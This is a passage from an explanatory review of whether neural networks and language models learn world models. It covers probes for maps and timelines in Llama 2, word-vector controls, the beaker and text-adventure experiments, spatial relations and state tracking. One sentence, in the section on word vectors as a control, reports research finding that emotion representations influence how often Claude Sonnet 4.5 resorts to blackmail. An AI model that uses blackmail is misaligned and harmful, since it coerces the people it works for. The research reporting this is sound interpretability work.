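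The original theorem is also limited to agents that can observe the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't observe. Cifuentes extends the result to partly hidden environments, as do Goyal and Yadav in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. Goyal and Yadav assume that the researcher can reset the environment, recreate a history and query the agent again. They recover a model of the agent's next observations, such as the robot vacuum's next camera picture, but not necessarily of the hidden state.

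Richens and colleagues criticise the usual evidence for models inside networks. A probe has to be trained, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the probe. This criticism applies well to the floor plans drawn from the blind agents' memories. Richens and colleagues also argue that interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to an edited state already assumes that it has a causal model. This is less convincing, since researchers can test an edit without assuming that it will work. The edits to the Sokoban agent could have failed, as those to the pendulum models did.

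The recovery procedure can also miss a model that a probe would find. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, which makes its choices a poor guide to what it has learned. Similarly, the large taxi network had a nearly complete map but sometimes failed to track its location.

None of these theorems explains the maps and plans in the two agents that researchers examined. The Sokoban agent has a single goal and can make irreversible mistakes, which the 2025 theorem excludes. The blind agents pursue only one kind of goal and can't observe the walls. A model can evidently form in an agent that is far from general, and the sighted navigators may be doing well without one.

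Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to existing agents that accept any goal of the kind used in the theorem. With a model-free agent, a researcher could combine the procedure with an intervention. If the agent's choices imply a probability of 0.7 for crossing the threshold, and a probe can find that number in its activations, the researcher could change it to 0.9 and repeat the procedure. If the agent uses the number, it should then switch from west to east at k = 9 instead of k = 7.

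## Large language models: places, times and described situations

The taxi network only had to represent Manhattan, and the Othello networks only a board. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to continue text on almost any subject, so it could contain a world model in two senses. It might store lasting information about the world in its weights, such as that Lyon is south-east of Paris. It might also form a temporary model of whatever its prompt describes, such as a kitchen where someone has just emptied the kettle. A network could do one without the other, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

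### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map from Llama 2, a family of Meta language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models one at a time and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of one) of each name. They then fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude, or for a date, and tested them on other names. The table gives the share of variation the probes accounted for.

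| Names | Quantity predicted | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
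| New York Times headlines | Publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Probes with a hidden layer did little or no better than linear probes, so any information the models store about position and date is mostly in linear form. Asking for a place's location before naming it made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark say that such a map is only one of the "basic ingredients" of a world model, and not a causal model of how the world changes. They also point out that their probes could succeed without any map. The model might have a separate direction for each country that records only whether a place is in that country. A probe for latitude could then multiply "in France" by 46, "in Japan" by 36, and so on, and add up the results. It would give every place in France the latitude of the country's middle, although nothing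 in the model itself relates France to Japan.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They scored the prediction for each place by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so zero is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the largest model, the average score worsened from 0.071 to 0.164 for the left-out countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, since the model might still have features for larger regions that cross national borders.

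The researchers also intervened on single neurons in the smallest model. One neuron's activation rose with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. Switching off another neuron, which responded to location, cut the probability of "Europe" after "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" to about a seventh of its original value.

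These examples show that the neurons affect the output, but less clearly that they do so as parts of a map or timeline. The researchers list only the ten places in their sample of Wikipedia text where switching off each neuron did the most harm. For the neuron that had changed the decades, two of the ten were digits of a year, and most of the others were in titles of songs or albums. The researchers also didn't move a city to a new position in the model's representation and check whether the model's answers changed to match, as others have done with a disc in Othello and a taxi in Manhattan.

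### How a table of words can contain a calendar

Counts of which words occur together already contain some geographic information, so Kenneth Li and colleagues wanted more evidence before calling such maps *learned*. To see how counts can capture such structure, suppose we count how often the names of the four seasons occur near one another in a large body of text and get the following scores.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
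|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The seasons can be represented as points, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Every score in the table is then the product of the two seasons' first coordinates, plus the product of their second coordinates, plus 1. Spring and summer give 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, while spring and autumn give −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The four points lie on a circle in calendar order. A program that compresses the table into two coordinates per season and a constant will find this circle without any information about the Earth's orbit.

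*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) generalises this. When two words' chance of occurring together depends mainly on how far apart their times or places are, the representations of cyclic times form a circle, those of historical dates a curved line, and those of places a curved sheet. The paper proves this for simple word vectors and reports that the predictions also hold for larger language models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) searched the smallest Llama 2 model for such structures, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data, and found one for release dates and another for places in the United States.

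A map derived from word counts is still a map. Texts mention neighbouring towns together partly because people travel between them, so the counts contain real geography. But we should be less impressed when a probe finds that geography in a language model if word counts can account for it.

### Word vectors as a control

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the map can be recovered from word counts alone. He repeated the probes for places worldwide and for historical figures with *static word vectors*, which assign each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it. A name with several words gets the average of their vectors, and no network processes it. Paris in France and Paris in Texas get the same vector, so he also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, trained on the words around links to each article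 and on its links with other articles. Pythia, in the table below, is a smaller language model than Llama 2.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Median error in location | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
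| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Plain word vectors accounted for about half the variation, and article vectors came close to Llama 2 on dates. On places, the article vectors match Pythia in variation explained, but Pythia's typical error is half as large, so Barenholtz's conclusion that the two match holds only for the first measure. The article vectors also have an advantage because the article already identifies which Paris is meant, while a language model has to infer it.

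Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' lead comes from putting places in the right country, which can also be learned from word associations. Guessing the average location in each place's country would account for 96 to 97 per cent of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude in Llama 2, and close to zero for GloVe.

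Barenholtz's further analysis suggests that this understates what Llama 2 contains. Fitting a probe to places worldwide reduces its total error, nearly all of which lies between countries, so using weaker information about where a place is within its country would improve the fit very little. When he removed everything in the activations that could be predicted from the country and fitted a new probe, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed whatever GloVe could predict. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for American places also suggest that the model represents more than the country, since all the places are in the United States, though knowing the state would help to tell them apart.

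He also left out whole continents, and every representation did worse than guessing a single average location. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was 142 degrees for GloVe and 153 for Llama 2. This failure is weak evidence about whether a model stores a globe, because even a perfect map can fail the test. Suppose a model stores each place on the equator as a point on a circle, (cos λ, sin λ), where λ is its longitude. The best linear probe for places spread evenly from 0 to 150 degrees east is never more than 10 degrees off within that range, but it puts a place at 90 degrees west at about 57 degrees east, an error of 147 degrees.

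### Same words, different place

Barenholtz suggests testing cases where word associations suggest a different answer from the facts. One could, for example, give a language model two openings, "After sailing from Dover to Calais, the ferry" and "After sailing from Calais to Dover, the ferry". They contain the same words, so the averages of their word vectors are identical. If a probe fitted to ordinary place names correctly read the ferry's position at the word "ferry" in both, the model must have done more than collect associations.

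Even if a probe can read the passengers' position from a model's activations, the model might not use it. A researcher could change the activations until the probe's output changes from "France" to "England", then ask the model which currency the passengers need and whether they should put their watches forward or back. If both answers change to suit England, the model uses the position to answer different questions, not just as a cue for one particular word.

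The difference between decoding and use also matters for commercial models. Barenholtz discusses work by Nicholas Sofroniew and others, who used stories that avoided naming the emotion to find directions for emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On similar stories, static word vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Successful decoding was therefore weak evidence that Claude represents emotions in any deeper sense. But Sofroniew and others also report that these representations influence Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorts to blackmail. The comparison with word vectors can't account for that influence, because word vectors have no behaviour.

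### Beakers, chests and keys

A model that has read about the ferry must combine what it has stored about Calais with what the sentence has just told it. To isolate the second part, researchers describe situations that exist only in the prompt. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, did this with BART and T5, two early language models. (Belinda Li, who led this work, is not the Kenneth Li of the Othello study.)

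One set of texts, Alchemy, lists the contents of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. Another, TextWorld, contains text adventures in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. After "You pick up the key", the chest that held it is empty, although no sentence states this. Some facts may also remain unknown, such as whether the key fits a door the player hasn't tried. Linguists call the set of situations still compatible with a text its *information state*. It is similar to the belief state from the hidden Markov processes but less detailed, since it records which situations are possible but not how likely they are.

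The researchers trained the models a little further on each kind of text, then fitted linear probes to classify statements about each object as true, false or unknown. In Alchemy, the probe was trained to predict a beaker's *final* contents from the activations at the words describing its *initial* contents. This can work because the part of BART and T5 that they probed processes the whole text at once, so activations at early words can depend on later ones.

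| Representation | Beakers right | Whole Alchemy situations right | TextWorld objects right | Whole TextWorld situations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 after further training | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5 without further training | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

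General training on text contributed much more than training on beakers and chests. But the first column is less impressive than it looks, because 62.7 per cent of beakers end as they began. A probe that got all of those right would need to get only about a third of the changed ones right to reach 75.5 per cent. The actual probe may have got more of the changed beakers right and some unchanged ones wrong, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

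The intervention provides better evidence that the activations represent the beakers' contents. The researchers took two texts with the same initial list, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second beaker drained. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first. No text had produced this combination, but if the activations represent the contents, they should now represent both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was compatible with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two original texts. For BART the figure was 57.7 per cent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 per cent.

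Kenneth Li and colleagues classify this as a *local* world model, because there is no evidence that the same directions represent anything in text that isn't about beakers. They suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. They also accept that a probe that is far from perfect can still be evidence that a network has learned more than memorised phrases, though the network might then be combining a partial world model with various shortcuts.

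### Above, below, left and right

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used prompts that describe where a few objects are in relation to each other, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. They proposed that a model of space should represent "above" and "below" as opposite directions, "above" and "left" as perpendicular directions, and "above and to the left" as the sum of the "above" and "left" directions.

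Linear probes of a small Llama 3.2 model identified spatial relations almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt contains a word such as "above" just before the probe is applied. The geometry is less tidy than the paper's title suggests. For a pair of directions, the angle between one and the reverse of the other would be 0 degrees if they were exact opposites and 90 if they were unrelated. At layer 24, it was 15 degrees for left and right, 63 for above and below, and 84 for in front and behind. After the researchers reduced the activations to the few dimensions that varied most, all three angles fell to 12 degrees or less. Sums of two directions missed the diagonal directions by an average of 67 degrees in the full space and 6 in the reduced one. The model may well contain a neat set of axes, but these account for only part of how it represents spatial phrases.

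Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the model's activations and report that the model uses this direction. They counted a success when the output contained the right relation word. An edit could pass this test by making the word "above" more likely, without changing the position of any object in the represented scene. A test would be more convincing if it used a relation that the prompt only implies, such as the book being above the table in the example. If a researcher changed the cup's position from above the table to below it, a model of the scene should also place the book below the table.

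### Tracking changes without the steps in between

Working out where an object is in a story may take two steps or dozens. A person following a shell game updates the position of each cup after every swap. A transformer could do the same by using one layer per swap, but it would run out of layers in a long game. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how language models trained on this problem solve it. The models received a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects and had to give the resulting order.

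The networks combined neighbouring rearrangements and showed no sign of the step-by-step method. Suppose the objects start in the order ABCD, and the moves swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. The step-by-step method applies each move in turn, giving BACD, BCAD, CBAD and finally CBDA. The other method merges the moves in pairs before applying them to the objects.

| Moves merged | Places from which the new order takes its objects |
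|---|---|
| First two | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| Last two | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| All four | 3, 2, 4, 1 |

Applying the last row to ABCD gives CBDA, as before. Each layer doubles the number of moves that a merged rule covers, so three layers are enough for eight moves and six layers are enough for 64.

Some of the trained networks used only this method, while others combined it with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An order reached by an even number of swaps can't also be reached by an odd number, so knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. A network can compute parity in a fixed number of layers and then work out the rest by merging. The networks that used the shortcut were often less reliable on long sequences. The method a network learned varied between training runs, but training the network on a related task first could influence which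 one it learned.

Partway through the calculation, the activations after the last move contain the effect that a run of moves would have on any order of the objects, but they don't yet contain an order. A probe for the current state would find nothing there, even though the network is computing exactly how the moves change the state. Researchers using Kenneth Li and colleagues' criteria, which require only a represented state, would miss this stage.

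The researchers chose the task of rearranging five or more objects because any task in a large class, including tracking a simple machine with finitely many states, can be rewritten in that form. They suggest that ordinary language models may use these methods, but don't claim to have found them doing so with stories or conversations.

Some situations are easier to track than a shell game. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the mathematics of their updates and relates the types to network designs. If the only instructions for a lamp are "turn it on" and "turn it off", a reader can ignore all but the last one. If the instruction is "press the switch", the reader has to know whether the number of presses was even or odd. A model could follow the first kind of story perfectly and fail on the second, so a result on one type of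 "state tracking" task is weak evidence about the others.

### When the model continues a story wrongly

When T5 continued a text in which someone had drained a beaker, 7 per cent of its continuations were inconsistent with that beaker being empty. The activations may still have represented the beaker as full, or they may have represented it as empty, and the part of the network that writes the next sentence may not have used that information. Belinda Li and colleagues say that their experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

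A network can represent a situation correctly and still fail to use that representation. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network made some of its illegal turns while the correct intersection still had the strongest signal. A researcher could test T5 for the same failure by probing only the cases where it makes errors. If the probe reads "empty" in most of them, the model has formed the representation but failed to use it, and more training on describing beakers would be the wrong remedy.

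Given this distinction, a language model's wrong answer about where the book is doesn't show that it never represented the scene. But a correct representation in layer 16 is little help to a user who needs the right answer.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who worked on LeJEPA, thinks large language models are the wrong way to get a world model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a talk he gave in Paris after leaving Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. He considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but says they won't lead to real intelligence. One of his reasons is that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

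His other argument is that planning requires a model that can predict the consequences of an agent's own actions. A map of cities doesn't do that, as Gurnee and Tegmark would agree. An agent carrying a full cup across a room needs to know what would happen if it walked faster or tilted its hand, including in cases nobody has described.

The evidence on places gives some support to the argument about text. New York's schools, churches and housing projects are all in well-documented databases, but people write about most of them far less than about Paris, and the probes for them performed poorly even in the largest model. People presumably write even less about how far one can tilt a cup. However, a network can still form a map from limited information. The blind navigation agents received only their own position and heading, and their memories came to contain information about walls. Text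 also records what many people have seen, so a model trained on it can learn indirectly from their observations. Many current chatbots also learn from images and from trial and error on tasks such as programming, so an argument about text alone applies less directly to them.

The networks that combined rearrangements partly address the question of planning. They worked out the results of long series of actions, including series that were not in their training data. But they were trained for that task, the actions had exact and simple effects, and the networks didn't have to choose among them. Their success shows that a transformer can learn dynamics, but not that ordinary language models have learned the dynamics of cups.

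Richens and colleagues' theorem supports a more general reply to LeCun. If a language model became competent at a wide enough range of long tasks, one could work out from its choices how likely its actions were to lead to each outcome, so LeCun couldn't consistently accept its competence and deny that it had any such information. He could reply that language models are not that competent, or that the theorem's conditions (a fully visible world with no irreversible mistakes, for instance) don't hold for cups. Either reply would make the dispute about what the systems can do, which seems easier to settle than whether text is the right kind of data.

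LeCun's own approach needs similar proof. LeJEPA's guarantee covers only the recovery of a state, so a network trained that way still has to learn what actions do.

### About the world or about the text

Even if Llama 2 contains an accurate map of France and uses it, the map might represent what people write about France rather than France itself. Williams, who warned that even a warehouse can be made to match a floor plan, asks in the title of the same paper whether structural correspondences can give a language model's internal states content about the real world. On the account described in that paper, a correspondence can do so only if it explains the system's success at a task. This is a difficulty for a model trained only on text, because its task seems to be predicting text.

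If every guidebook puts a village on the wrong side of a mountain, a model that has learned the village's true position will predict the guidebooks' text less accurately than a model that has learned the guidebooks' mistake. Successful prediction therefore depends on matching the books, and on matching the terrain only where the books are right. Similarly, the circle of four points for the seasons matches both the calendar and the table of word counts, but if the task is to reproduce the table, the match with the table explains the success.

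The taxi network is an easier case because a program generated its routes from the real street map. The text always matches the city, so nobody has to decide which of them the network represents.

Whether a language model represents the world or only the text it was trained on could depend on what people use it for. If hikers ask a model trained on guidebooks for directions to a mountain village and reach it, the guidebooks can explain their success only if they are right about the mountain. The match between the model's map and the terrain then partly explains the hikers' success, and on this account the map could be about the terrain. If the hikers end up on the wrong side of the mountain, the model has still represented the guidebooks faithfully, which is what its training rewarded.
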